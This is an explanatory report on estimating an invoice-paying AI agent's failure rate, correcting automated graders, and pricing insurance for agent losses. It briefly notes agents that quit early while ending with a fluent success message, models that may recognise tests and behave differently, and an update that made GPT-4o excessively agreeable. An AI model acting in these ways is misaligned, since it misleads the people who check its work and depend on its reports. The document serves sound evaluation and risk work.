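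Counting only technical errors in the surrounding system, such as rejected logins, would probably miss most of an agent's failures. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), specialists found 841 errors in 148 traces of agents that searched the web or fixed software. Badly formatted output and ignored instructions made up 42% of them. System errors were rare, so an alarm that responded only to those would have missed nearly all of the 841. The mix isn't typical, because the researchers gave one of the two agents extra rules to provoke mistakes. Many of the formatting and instruction errors also did little harm.

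The agent's closing note is no better a guide. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) study "silent failures", in which an agent stops before the task is done, raises no error and ends with a fluent message. Their agent serves simulated airline and shop customers, and they judge each run by the final state of the database. When they asked a language model to judge the same runs from the text, its confidence scores separated good runs from bad ones no better than chance, partly because both can end with the same polite message. The invoice company should likewise judge runs by the ledger and the bank statement.

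The wording of the definition matters too. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru et al., 2026) compared an automatic grader, Sauron, with human labels on 2,586 criteria. The two disagreed on 65. In 62 of those cases they differed over how to read the criterion, not over the evidence, and the grader's reading was usually stricter. "Wrong amount" could lead to similar disagreements unless the company decides in advance whether it includes a one-cent rounding difference or a missed early-payment discount.

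### Choosing the denominator

Suppose the agent passes 2,000 of the month's 20,000 invoices to clerks and pays the other 18,000, of which 126 go wrong. The failure rate is 0.63% of all invoices, or 0.70% of those the agent paid. After an update, it passes 6,000 invoices to clerks and pays 14,000, with 70 failures. The rates fall to 0.35% and 0.50%, but the agent may be no better at any particular invoice and may only be passing more of the difficult ones to clerks, who now have three times as many invoices to handle. The company should therefore report the share of invoices passed to clerks next to the failure rate.

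Repeated attempts can distort the rate as well. If the agent fails twice on an invoice and pays it correctly on the third attempt, counting by run gives two failures out of three, while counting by invoice gives none. For payments, the count by invoice is closer to what the business cares about. The examples below assume one run per invoice.

A company can also learn little from a failure rate of 0.63% until it knows how often its clerks make the same mistakes. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, only 39% of teams compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the work, and 26% said they had no meaningful baseline.

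### How deployers check their agents

The same survey is the main source on how companies judge their agents' work. Pan and colleagues selected 86 deployed systems from 306 valid responses. All questions were optional, and only 31 of the 86 respondents answered the one about evaluation methods. Of those 31, 74% used human checking, 52% used a language model as a grader and 42% used fixed rules.

Respondents could choose several methods, so the 74% is the share that used people at all. In their abstract, Pan and colleagues describe it as the share that depended primarily on people, which is a stronger claim than the question supports. With only 31 answers, the true share could be anywhere from about 57% to 86% from sampling error alone. The 75% of teams reported to have no benchmark were 15 of the 20 teams interviewed. The other five had built their own test sets.

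Every interviewed team that used a model as a grader also had people check runs. Some sent the runs with low confidence scores to experts and checked a random share of the rest. The random share is essential for estimating a rate, since it can reveal failures among runs that the grader scored with high confidence. Other teams had to wait to learn whether a run had succeeded. Agents used in insurance, for example, got feedback only when a loss occurred or a patient's approval came late.

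### Labelling a sample by hand

The simplest way to estimate the failure rate is for staff to check a random sample of runs, which requires no automatic grader. Suppose they check 1,000 of the month's runs and find six failures. The estimate is 0.6%, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 1.3%, or roughly 55 to 260 failed runs a month. At two minutes per run, the work takes about 33 hours. If a second person labels 100 of the same runs without seeing the first person's labels, their disagreements will show where the definition of failure is unclear.

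Runs that a supplier has complained about don't belong in this sample unless they were drawn by chance, because adding them deliberately would make the estimated failure rate too high. The company can count known failures separately.

Some labels also change over time. If suppliers take up to 90 days to report a missing payment, September's rate isn't final until the end of December. A company can compare months fairly by using the same waiting time for each, such as what it knew about August and September after 30 days. Otherwise the latest month will nearly always look best, because its failures have had the least time to be reported.

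### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A language model can grade all 20,000 runs, but it will miss some failures and flag some good runs. Suppose it flags 300 runs, or 1.5%. It catches 80% of failures (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of good runs (its false-alarm rate). The flagged runs are a mixture of the two groups, so the company can work backwards to the failure rate:

```
flagged = failure rate × sensitivity + (1 − failure rate) × false alarms

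failure rate = (flagged − false alarms) / (sensitivity − false alarms)
             = (0.015 − 0.010) / (0.80 − 0.010)
             = 0.63%, or about 127 runs
```

This correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, dates from 1978 and is also used for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that grade other models. With these error rates, the uncorrected figure overstates the failure rate when the true rate is below about 4.8% and understates it above that.

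The result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate:

| | False alarms 1.0% | False alarms 1.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on failed runs | 101 | 20 |
| Flags on good runs | 199 | 280 |
| Total flags | 300 | 300 |
| Estimated failures | 127 (0.63%) | 25 (0.13%) |

A difference of 0.4 percentage points in the false-alarm rate changes the estimate fivefold, because good runs far outnumber bad ones. At a rate of 1.5%, false alarms alone would account for all 300 flags.

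The company has to estimate the grader's error rates from runs that people have already labelled, and this adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues start from an approximate variance for the corrected rate:

```
[ p(1 − p)/n  +  (1 − r)² f(1 − f)/g  +  r² s(1 − s)/b ]  /  (s − f)²

p   flagged rate            n   runs graded
f   false-alarm rate        g   labelled good runs
s   sensitivity             b   labelled failures
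r   corrected failure rate
```

Suppose the company has labels for 100 failures, of which the grader flagged 80, and for 1,000 good runs, of which it flagged 10. Lee and colleagues' interval, which adds small adjustments to this formula, extends from zero to 1.4%, or up to about 275 failures a month. This interval is no better than the one the company would get by having people check 1,000 random runs without a grader. The middle term, for false alarms, accounts for over 90% of the variance, so labelling more good runs helps most. With 10,000 labelled good runs, the interval narrows to between 0.3% and 1.0%, or about 60 to 200 failures a month.

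Lee and colleagues also give an example in which 200 labels are enough for an interval ten percentage points wide. An interval that wide may be fine for a benchmark on which models score 60% or 70%, but it is too wide to be useful for a failure rate below 1%.

Checking all 300 flagged runs takes much less staff time, about ten hours. The company then doesn't have to estimate the false-alarm rate and only has to correct for failures the grader missed. If staff find 101 real failures, dividing by the grader's sensitivity of 0.8 gives an estimated total of about 126. With sensitivity estimated from the same 100 failures, the range is roughly 110 to 145.

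This works only if those 100 failures resemble the ones in the month's runs. Failures that have already been found, and faults that engineers insert on purpose, may be easier to detect than the rest. A grader that reads the PDF, the ledger and the trace may catch most wrong amounts but be unable to tell a good forgery from a real change of bank. If none of the 100 labelled failures was a forgery, dividing by 0.8 doesn't account for the forgeries the grader missed. The company should estimate sensitivity separately for each type of failure, and name the types for which it can't.

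### How well automatic graders do

Sanayei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI built Sauron, one of the best graders so far. One part of the program examines the trace and the system's final state and proposes claims, such as "the stored total is $1,147". A separate part checks each claim against its source. Sauron can mark a criterion as met only if the checked claims support that verdict.

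In a test on 637 pairs of personal-assistant runs, each with one faulty version and one clean version, Sauron caught 97% of the faults and flagged 2% of the clean runs. Half of the test runs were faulty, but the invoice agent fails far less often. In a month with 127 failures, a grader with those error rates would flag 123 of them along with about 397 good runs, so fewer than one in four flagged runs would be a real failure. Checking those 520 runs would still be far less work than checking all 20,000. Naagarajan and Streif conclude from their own detector that such tools should rank runs for people to review rather than replace the review.

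A grader needs both the trace and the final state. In some faulty runs, the agent tried to save a change but the system didn't save it. Two rival graders that had the full trace flagged the clean versions of these runs more often than the faulty ones. Sauron compared the agent's actions with the result and separated the faulty runs from the clean ones perfectly. For the invoice agent, that would mean checking that the ledger holds the account number that update_supplier was supposed to write.

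Sauron cost about $0.21 per run in this test. At that price, grading all 20,000 invoices would cost $4,200 a month, though a run with only four tool calls should be cheaper.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Companies can estimate a failure rate without knowing where each run went wrong, but they need to know this to fix the agent, and people find it hard to work out. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures by teams of agents in a dataset called Who&When. Three experts looked for the decisive error in each failure, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The experts spent 84 hours on this, about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

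People seem to agree more easily on what kind of failure occurred. MAST, a 2025 taxonomy for teams of agents, has 14 kinds, which *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) summarises as failures of design, coordination and verification. Three people independently labelled 15 traces and reached a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The invoice agent works alone, so the coordination failures mostly don't apply to it. Deshpande and colleagues criticise MAST for leaving out system errors, which their own taxonomy includes.

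Language models were poor at locating faults in 2025 and have improved a good deal since:

| Test | What the grader must name | Best result in the 2025 paper | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | The responsible agent | 53.5% | 72.3% (Deng and colleagues) |
| Who&When | The exact step | 14.2% | 52.7% (Deng and colleagues) |
| TRAIL, web research | The step and type of each error | 18% | 44% (Sanayei and colleagues) |
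| TRAIL, software repair | The step and type of each error | 5% | 10% (Sanayei and colleagues) |

Deng and colleagues' method first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces a suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects. Part of the improvement comes from better models, since one of the 2025 methods reaches 37.5% accuracy on exact steps when it runs on a 2026 model. Accuracy also depends on the system being diagnosed. *FALAT* (June 2026) found the exact step in 46.0% of failures by agent teams that an algorithm had assembled, but in only 29.1% of failures by a team that people had designed.

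The TRAIL results aren't strictly comparable. Sanayei and colleagues measure the share of labelled errors that the grader found. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) defines the score as the share of the grader's reported errors that match a label, so a grader that reports too many errors would score worse. But Sanayei and colleagues also ran TRAIL's original method on the same new model with their own scoring, and it reached only 22% on web research and 4% on software repair, so their method adds something beyond a better model.

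Higher scores on a newer test, Who&When Pro, deserve more caution. Deng and colleagues reach 80.3%, but the same model reaches 69.7% when it is just given the whole log and asked for the faulty step. That simpler approach reaches only 17.9% on the original Who&When. Researchers created the failures in Pro by inserting errors, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in the dataset that may let a grader pick the right step without comparing it with other steps.

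Some failures have no decisive step. In Naagarajan and Streif's data, only 66 of 596 failures contained an action that made success impossible. In the others, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded, and the label was placed by convention near the end of the run. Always choosing the last step, without reading the run, matched the label 67% to 96% of the time, depending on the set of runs. The invoice company can therefore trust its count of failures more than an automatic breakdown of where they began.

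### A month with no known fraud

For the most expensive failures, the company may have nothing to count. Suppose it learns of no payment to a fraudster in a month of 20,000 runs. The true rate could still be above zero, and the upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which a clean month would happen only 5% of the time:

```
(1 − rate)^20,000 = 0.05
rate ≈ 3 / 20,000 = 0.015%, or about three payments a month
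```

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the number on top is always about three, however many runs there are. It assumes that the runs are independent and that the company would notice every case. Both assumptions are doubtful here, and the limit rises quickly when they fail:

| Situation | Upper limit per month |
|---|---|
| Runs are independent and the company notices every case | 3 payments |
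| The company notices half of the cases | 6 payments |
| The company notices one case in ten | 30 payments |
| Each of 400 suppliers sends 50 invoices, and a fault affects all of a supplier's invoices or none | 3 suppliers, or 150 payments |

In the last row, the company has 400 independent observations instead of 20,000. If a single fault could affect every supplier at once, a month without failures would count as only one observation, which is too few for the rule to give a useful limit.

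The larger problem is that most invoices are genuine, so a month without fraudulent payments may mean only that nobody attempted fraud. To measure how well the agent resists fraud, the company has to divide the number of forged invoices the agent paid by the total number of forged invoices received. Suppose the company later identifies five forgeries, all of which the agent refused. The rule of three is too rough for so few cases, but the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 45% on the share of forgeries the agent would pay.

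The company can get a better figure by sending forged invoices to a copy of the agent that can't move money. If it sends 300 and the agent refuses them all, the upper limit on the agent's failure rate is about 1% for forgeries like those. Fraudsters adapt, so the company should keep changing the tests. It also still needs a separate estimate of how many forgeries arrive each month.

### When the model or the instructions change

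If the same agent made all 240,000 runs in a year and never paid a fraudster, the rule of three would give an upper limit of one such payment every four months. But if the provider updated the model in March and the company rewrote the instructions in June, the runs before June came from agents that no longer exist. The limit for the current agent should be calculated from the runs since the latest change, although the earlier runs are still some evidence about how that agent behaves.

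Pan and colleagues found that a model update can break an agent whose instructions and tests engineers had fitted to the old model, so some teams kept the old model running alongside the new one. Rao and colleagues list detecting drift, a gradual change in how a system behaves, as an open problem in monitoring. A company should mark every change to the model, the instructions and the tools on any chart of the failure rate, and avoid drawing a single trend line across those changes.

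The grader's error rates can change when the agent is updated. Suppose flags rise from 300 to 360 after an update. If the company still uses the old false-alarm rate of 1%, its estimate rises from 127 failures to about 203. But if the new model writes longer notes that confuse the grader, raising the false-alarm rate to 1.4%, the corrected estimate is about 102. The company might then return to the worse model even though failures have fallen.

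Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind with real models. Fiedler measures a grader by its sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which gives 0 for a useless grader and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, the same grader scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Applying one correction to both models on these questions could produce a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. So the company needs freshly labelled runs after each model change, even if the grader hasn't changed.

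The work may also change while the agent stays the same. Suppose the agent fails on 0.4% of domestic invoices and 3% of foreign ones. If the foreign share rises from 5% to 15%, the overall failure rate rises from 0.53% to 0.79%. Separate rates for the two groups would show that the agent had not become worse at either.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the failure rate from 0.63% to 1.26% between two versions, staff would have to check about 3,700 runs of each, which would take nearly 250 hours. The company can avoid most of that work by giving both versions the same 3,700 invoices in a copy of the system that can't send money. Staff then need to check only the invoices where the versions would make different payments, because where the payments match, both versions are right or both are wrong, and the difference between their failure rates doesn't change. If the versions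 disagree on 5% of the invoices, staff have 185 to check, which takes about six hours.

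## Estimating losses and pricing them

A version of the invoice agent that fails less often can still cost the company more, because some failures are far more expensive than others. An invoice paid two days late may cost nothing, while a payment to a thief can cost thousands of dollars. The company therefore needs to estimate its losses in dollars as well as the agent's failure rate.

Suppose that 5% of failed runs end in a payment the company can't get back, that these payments cost $4,000 on average, and that the other failures cost too little to matter. The automatic grader's 300 flags could mean 127 failures a month or only 25, depending on its false-alarm rate, and the expected loss changes in proportion:

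```
failures × irreversible share × average cost = expected loss

127 × 5% × $4,000 = $25,400 a month, or $1.27 per run
 25 × 5% × $4,000 =  $5,000 a month, or $0.25 per run
```

The average cost is uncertain too, because 127 failures include only about six irreversible payments. If five of them cost $1,700 each and the sixth costs $15,500, the average is $4,000. In a month without the $15,500 loss, the company might conclude that its losses had fallen by about two-thirds. It should estimate the average from at least a year of losses. It can also check the ledger for the agent's largest payments, since any of them could go to the wrong account.

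### What protocol messages add

MCP messages supply some of the inputs to this calculation:

| Part of the model | What MCP messages provide | What the company needs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Calls per tool, and dollar amounts if the tool's author marks them for headers | Payments that bypass the gateway |
| Type of action | The tool's name | A judgement of how hard the action is to undo |
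| Role | The tools that each server offers the agent | The permissions of the agent's login, and any limits the servers enforce |
| Frequency of loss | Technical errors only | Labelled runs |
| Cost of a loss | The amount the agent tried to pay | The amount the company recovered |

Separate counts for payments and changes of bank details also help the company decide how to use staff time. Suppose the month's 100 changes of bank details account for $15,000 of the $25,400 expected loss. That is $150 per change, compared with about 52 cents for each of the other 19,900 invoices. If staff time costs $45 an hour, a ten-minute call to the supplier about a change costs $7.50. A call that prevents 80% of the losses saves $120 on average. A two-minute check of any other invoice costs $1.50 and can't save more than 52 cents on average. The company should call about every change of bank details and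 rely on sampling for most other invoices.

The company can also use tool names to sort actions by how hard they are to undo, though it shouldn't rely on tool authors' labels for this.

Permissions can cap losses. If the payment server rejects anything above $10,000, no single call through it can lose more than that, whatever the model does. This limit would have blocked the $15,500 payment. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) argues that insurers should make an agent's autonomy a main factor in pricing because it affects the frequency and size of claims. A model that drafts invoices for a person to approve is a much smaller risk than the same model sending payments.

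Insurers usually estimate exposure from a company's size or revenue, which is a poor guide to how much its agents do. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues would prefer to measure use directly, much as some motor insurers collect data from the vehicles they cover (*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, 2026). They list MCP tool calls, the model version and the frequency of high-impact actions among the data that insurers could get from model providers and cloud companies.

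### From a tool log to an insured loss

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai et al., 2026) describes a way to use the log of a run to price insurance for it. Each price is for an "episode", which combines one customer, one task and one trace, because the same action can be harmless for one customer and very expensive for another.

Software first sorts each tool call into a class, such as read, write, message, financial or delete. It then scores the actions, combines their scores into one for the run, converts that into a probability of loss and applies the terms of the insurance contract:

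```
action score       r = α × [w₁σ(β) + w₂γ + w₃δ + w₄ε]
run score          R = (1 − κ) × average(r) + κ × CVaR_q(r)
loss probability   p = σ(aR + b)
insured loss       L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | Irreversibility, from 0 to 1 |
| β | Blast radius: how many files, records or people the action can affect |
| γ | Uncertainty about whether the agent chose the right action |
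| δ | The action's position in the run |
| ε | Attribution: how clearly the logs would show that the agent caused a loss |
| w₁ to w₄ | Weights that add up to 1; for financial work they are 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5 |
| σ | A function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1: σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) |
| CVaR_q(r) | The average of the highest action scores; with q = 0.8, the highest fifth |
| κ | The weight on those highest scores, set at 0.4 |
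| a, b | Two numbers fitted to past runs, with defaults of 6 and −3 |
| v | The average of ε over the run |
| S | The size of the loss if one occurs |
| D | The deductible, which the customer pays first |
| C | The limit, which is the most the insurer covers |
| ρ | The share that the customer pays after the deductible |
| E[…] | The average over the possible sizes of loss |

The formula multiplies everything else by irreversibility (α), so an action that only reads data scores zero. By default, α is 0.20 for a database entry that someone can undo, 0.80 for an email to an outsider, 0.90 for a completed financial transaction and 1.00 for a permanent deletion. Zero seems too low for some reads, such as the step in which the script read the bank key.

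The four tool calls in the forged-invoice run might score as follows, with β at 0.1, γ at 0.4, ε at 0.9 and δ rising to 1 by the last call:

| Call | α | r |
|---|---|---|
| read_invoice | 0 | 0 |
| query_ledger | 0 | 0 |
| update_supplier | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| send_payment | 0.90 | 0.66 |

The run score is 0.39, which the default settings convert into a 33% chance of loss. Only about 0.03% of the company's runs end in an irreversible loss, so the company would have to fit a and b to its own records, as Xu and colleagues recommend for each new field of work.

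Fitting them wouldn't solve a second problem. An ordinary run that reads an invoice, queries the ledger and makes a payment scores 0.40, slightly more than the run that also changes the bank account, because the extra low-scoring action pulls down the average. The company can correct this by raising α above about 0.3 for changes of bank details. But a genuine change of bank details and a forged one would still get the same score, because the agent makes the same calls in both cases.

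The contract terms then reduce what the insurer expects to pay. The factor v accounts for the possibility that the insurer may reject a claim if the logs don't show that the agent was responsible. For a $4,180 loss with a $1,000 deductible, a 10% customer share and a v of 0.9, the expected payment is 0.9 × 0.9 × $3,180, or about $2,576. The insurer multiplies this by the probability of loss.

The score can also trigger a review before an action takes effect. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a coding agent takes ten actions, one of which overwrites records in a live database. They calculate a 22% chance of loss, above the 15% threshold for stepping in. However, they use only the highest action score for the tail, while their stated setting averages the highest fifth, or two of the ten. Averaging those two gives about 13%, which wouldn't trigger a review.

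### How far the results support the method

Xu and colleagues report four main results:

| Test | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing 25,000 simulated episodes | Average error fell from $17,700 to $569 | The simulator derives the traces from the answer |
| Expert review of 300 coding traces | The expert left 295 labels unchanged | The expert saw labels that were already filled in |
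| Choosing which of 1,000 real coding traces to review | Tail loss fell by 72% | The savings are calculated, not observed |
| Ranking 5,000 real coding runs by risk of failure | AUC of 0.637, against 0.676 for a neural network | A failed task need not cause a financial loss |

The pricing result is the least informative about real agents. For each simulated run, the software draws a hidden probability of failure and creates the action scores by adding noise to it. The correct price is that probability multiplied by an average cost for the type of task, so the scores already contain most of the information needed to calculate it. The method was also compared with a weak baseline, a single price for all customers, who ranged from read-only users with $2,000 of assets at risk to finance departments with $250,000.

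The simulation illustrates why charging all customers a single price could fail commercially. Customers with little at stake would overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode and leave, and the insurer would have to raise the price for those who stayed.

The researchers set the dollar losses by rule rather than taking them from insurance claims involving AI agents, and used 31 public incidents to judge whether the amounts were plausible. One was Knight Capital's 2012 trading error, which cost about $460 million. The researchers' average loss for a financial task is $501,000, about 125 times the invoice agent's $4,000. They acknowledge that the results help compare pricing methods but don't provide final insurance rates.

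The expert review only partly supports the labels. People tend to accept pre-filled answers when they check them, and the expert fully endorsed the reasoning behind the loss in only 53.7% of the traces and partly endorsed it in the rest.

In the 72% result, tail loss is CVaR95, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. It fell to $3,069 when the method sent 18.8% of the traces for review. A simpler rule, which sent every trace with a dangerous type of tool, selected 25.7% of traces and left a tail loss of $5,018. Choosing traces by expected loss therefore looks more efficient than using a list of dangerous tools, but nobody reviewed these runs while they were happening. The researchers assumed how much of each loss a review would prevent, and they used the same rules to choose the traces and to calculate the savings.

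The ranking test used real outcomes. An AUC of 0.637 means that, given one failed run and one successful run, the method assigns the failed run the higher risk about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The neural network did so 68% of the time, but its scores would be harder to explain to a customer whose premium had gone up. The run score R alone had an AUC of only 0.548. Converting R into a probability with a and b doesn't change the order of the runs, so the method's AUC of 0.637 must depend on something besides R.

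The invoice agent might do even worse. In a small test on customer-service tasks, Xu and colleagues found that runs with few actions could be the failed ones, because a policy had stopped the agent from acting. An invoice agent that gives up and leaves a valid invoice unpaid would similarly get a low risk score.

### Why a price needs a bounded role

An insurer could improve on these rules by learning from past runs and their losses. Xu and colleagues prove a theorem about when this works. It compares two prices, one based only on which product the customer uses and another that also uses the customer's details and the trace. In slightly simplified notation, the following holds with probability at least 1 − η:

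```
error without trace − error with trace
        ≥  Δ − k × B² × G² × √[(d log n + log(1/η)) / n]

Δ   improvement that unlimited data would allow
n   number of past runs
d   number of features taken from each run
B   largest possible loss
G   limit on the size of the features, taken together
k   a constant
```

Errors here are average squared errors. The term after the minus sign is the penalty for learning from a limited number of runs. It shrinks as n grows, and once it is smaller than Δ, the insurer can be confident that using the traces improves the price.

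A bounded role keeps d small. If the software records five scores for each action and the agent takes at most ten actions, d is at most 50. An agent that may use any tool for any purpose has no natural limit on d. An insurer could still compress its behaviour into 50 numbers, but Xu and colleagues argue that customers and claims staff couldn't tell from those numbers which activities the policy covers.

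The theorem is more useful as an argument for narrow roles than as a guide to how much data an insurer needs. The required number of runs grows in proportion to B⁴G⁴d / Δ². Even if every loss is exactly $4,000, the trace predicts losses perfectly and the constants equal 1, the invoice company would need

```
50 / 0.0003175² ≈ 500 million runs
```

where 0.0003175 is the share of runs that end in an irreversible loss. At 240,000 invoices a year, that would take about 2,000 years. This is a worst-case guarantee, and an insurer could probably learn a useful price from far fewer runs. The theorem also doesn't prove that pricing is impossible without a bounded role.

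It assumes that all the runs come from one unchanging process. A new model or new instructions would break that assumption, and most companies will change one or the other long before they have recorded many losses.

### Past losses and forward-looking tests

This is Trout and colleagues' main objection to relying on loss histories. In July 2026 they wrote that the length of tasks agents can complete was doubling roughly every four months, so a table of past losses would describe agents that companies no longer use. They recommend testing the current system instead. Ordinary performance tests estimate how often it fails, and red teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave, gives an idea of how bad a failure could be.

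The best precedent for insurers of AI agents is nuclear power. Insurers in the 1970s had very little accident data, but they employed engineers and inspected plants. They estimated one serious incident in about 400 reactor-years, while a government report of the time estimated one in 20,000. The insurers' estimate turned out to be the right order of magnitude. This shows that inspection can make up for a short accident record, although a reactor changes much less from year to year than an AI agent does.

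The lead author and two other authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains a standard that requires quarterly tests of AI agents, so the company benefits if insurers rely on tests. Even so, the point about old data holds for failure rates.

A new model affects the cost of a loss less than it affects the failure rate. The cost of paying a thief depends mainly on the size of the invoice and how quickly the bank acts, and a new model changes neither. Trout and colleagues suggest estimating costs from similar incidents that didn't involve AI. The invoice company can estimate the cost of wrong payments from its own history, exposure from current gateway counts, and the failure rate from fresh tests plus a recent sample of real runs. It needs the real runs because a model may recognise a test and behave differently.

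### Breaking a fraud into steps

Some losses are too rare for either a history or a single test to give a good estimate. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, offer a method for such cases. They designed it for large-scale dangers, such as criminals using AI in cyberattacks, but a company can adapt its six steps to forged invoices:

1. Choose a scenario. Here, a thief emails an invoice with a new bank account.
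2. Divide it into parts that someone can estimate, such as the number of forgeries and the chance that each stage succeeds.
3. Estimate the risk without AI, from the period when clerks paid the invoices.
4. Choose a measurement that reflects the effect of AI, such as the share of forged test invoices that the agent pays.
5. Use this measurement to estimate how the agent changes each part.
6. Combine the parts into a loss estimate with a range.

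With invented figures, the result might be:

| | Clerks | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Forged invoices a month | 10 | 10 |
| Share that get past the mail filter | 50% | 50% |
| Share of those that someone or something pays | 2% | 4% |
| Share of payments the company can't recover | 80% | 80% |
| Average cost | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Expected loss a month | $960 | $1,920 |

The agent adds $960 a month to the expected loss from this kind of fraud, which the company can weigh against the wages it saves. The company can also use the table to estimate what a control is worth. A better mail filter that let through 25% of forgeries instead of 50% would halve the loss, regardless of how the agent behaved.

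If the 4% comes from a test in which the agent paid 12 of 300 forged invoices, the true share could be from about 2% to 7%, which gives a loss of $1,000 to $3,300. The other inputs are also uncertain. If four of them were twice as high as the company thought, the loss would be 16 times as high. All four are unlikely to be that far off at once, so Murray and colleagues draw random values for every input many times and report the spread of results.

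When there are no records for an input, experts estimate it individually, discuss their estimates as a group and then revise them. This can take each expert up to a month of part-time work for one model, so the invoice company should use experts only for questions that its records can't answer.

Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates the total risk when a few losses are extremely large, because their experts give ranges for averages, not worst cases. The method also leaves out some links between inputs. In the invoice example, a thief who succeeds once may send many more forgeries, which would raise the values in two rows of the table together.

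### One faulty update

The invoice company's largest risk may be that a single cause produces many losses at once, which is known as accumulation risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that the provider releases a faulty model update that raises the average loss per run from $1.27 to $50. A month with the fault would cost $1 million, equivalent to 250 lost payments of $4,000. Including this possibility raises the expected loss from $25,400 to about $35,100 a month.

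It has a much greater effect on how far losses vary. Xu and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the average loss per run:

```
variance = [(1 − q)s₀² + q s₁²] / N  +  q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

q          chance of the shared fault              1%
μ₀, μ₁     average loss per run without/with it    $1.27, $50
s₀², s₁²   variance of one run's loss without/with it
N          number of runs                          20,000
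```

The part divided by N comes from independent failures. It shrinks as the company handles more invoices, because good luck in some runs offsets bad luck in others.

The other part doesn't contain N, because the fault affects every run in the month. To see where it comes from, ignore the independent failures. The average loss then has only two possible values, $50 with probability q and $1.27 otherwise. Relative to the overall mean, a bad month is too high by (1 − q) times the gap between the two values, and a normal month is too low by q times the gap. Squaring these distances and weighting them by their probabilities gives q(1 − q) times the gap squared:

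```
0.01 × 0.99 × ($50 − $1.27)² = 23.5
square root                  = $4.85 per run
for 20,000 runs              ≈ $97,000 a month
```

The standard deviation therefore stays near $97,000 for 20,000 invoices, no matter how independent the other failures are. The next table compares the two parts of the variance for larger numbers of runs, assuming every irreversible payment costs $4,000.

| Number of runs | Standard deviation per run from independent failures | Standard deviation per run from the shared fault |
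|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $0.59 | $4.85 |
| 200,000 | $0.19 | $4.85 |
| 2,000,000 | $0.06 | $4.85 |

The loss would be near $25,000 in 99 months out of 100 and about $1 million in the other, so the standard deviation of $97,000 doesn't describe a typical month. CVaR95, the average loss in the worst 5% of months, is a better measure of the danger. It rises from about $48,000 without the fault to about $240,000 with it.

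An insurer that charged only for the expected loss would collect far too little. Xu and colleagues use a premium that also charges for the tail:

```
premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × CVaR95
```

Here θ is an allowance on top of the expected loss, and λ sets how much the insurer charges for tail loss. Applying the formula to the whole month with the usual values, θ = 0.05 and λ = 0.3, would give the invoice company a premium of about $41,000 without the faulty update and $109,000 with it, before any deductible.

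Even that may not be enough. In their simulations, premiums with λ at 0.3 covered claims and running costs in only 23.8% of trials. Raising λ to 1.0 increased this to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought the insurance. They also found that shared faults mattered less to the insurer than charging too little for the tail, at least when the chance of a fault was low. How much a shared fault matters also depends on the damage it does, and in the invoice example it accounts for nearly all the variation.

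The company can reduce this risk itself. The standard deviation of $97,000 assumes the fault lasts all month. If the company notices the fault and stops the agent after three days out of thirty, it falls to about $9,700. The company could also try each new version on 5% of its invoices first. Both measures depend on finding the fault quickly, and suppliers may take weeks to report a missing payment. A set of forged and genuine test invoices can reveal some faults within hours.

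### Many customers on the same model

An insurer normally protects itself by covering many customers, but this doesn't help much if they all use the same model. Suppose it covers 100 companies exactly like the invoice company. Its expected loss is about $3.5 million a month in every row below, but the standard deviation from faulty updates varies tenfold:

| When the faults occur | Standard deviation a month |
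|---|---|
| Separately at each company | $0.97 million |
| Separately at three providers, each used by a third of the companies | $5.6 million |
| At all the companies at once | $9.7 million |

The middle row is closest to the current market. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of companies' use of such models. Spreading customers evenly across three providers reduces the standard deviation by only about 40%.

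Xu and colleagues also show that if an insurer's assets per customer are less than the average loss in a bad month, its chance of being unable to pay is at least as high as the chance of the fault, no matter how many customers it has. A 1% chance each month comes to about 11% over a year.

A widespread fault of this kind is plausible. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, then withdrew it about a week later. Trout and colleagues point out that providers offer several families of models with different weaknesses, and that many developers keep a second provider as a backup. A backup is useful in an obvious outage, but it does little when a model keeps working and has become easier to fool.

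Customers can share other weaknesses. Three cloud companies supply about 60% of the computing services that agents run on, and a flaw in MCP or a popular tool could affect users of every model. A court ruling could make many companies liable for the same kind of mistake. Trout and colleagues consider accumulation risk low or manageable for now, partly because insurers exclude much of it, but they expect it to grow quickly.

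### What insurance covers

Many companies have some insurance for AI agents without knowing how much. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate from March 2026 that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that don't mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover. They haven't charged for the risk, and the customer may have to go to court to learn whether the policy applies.

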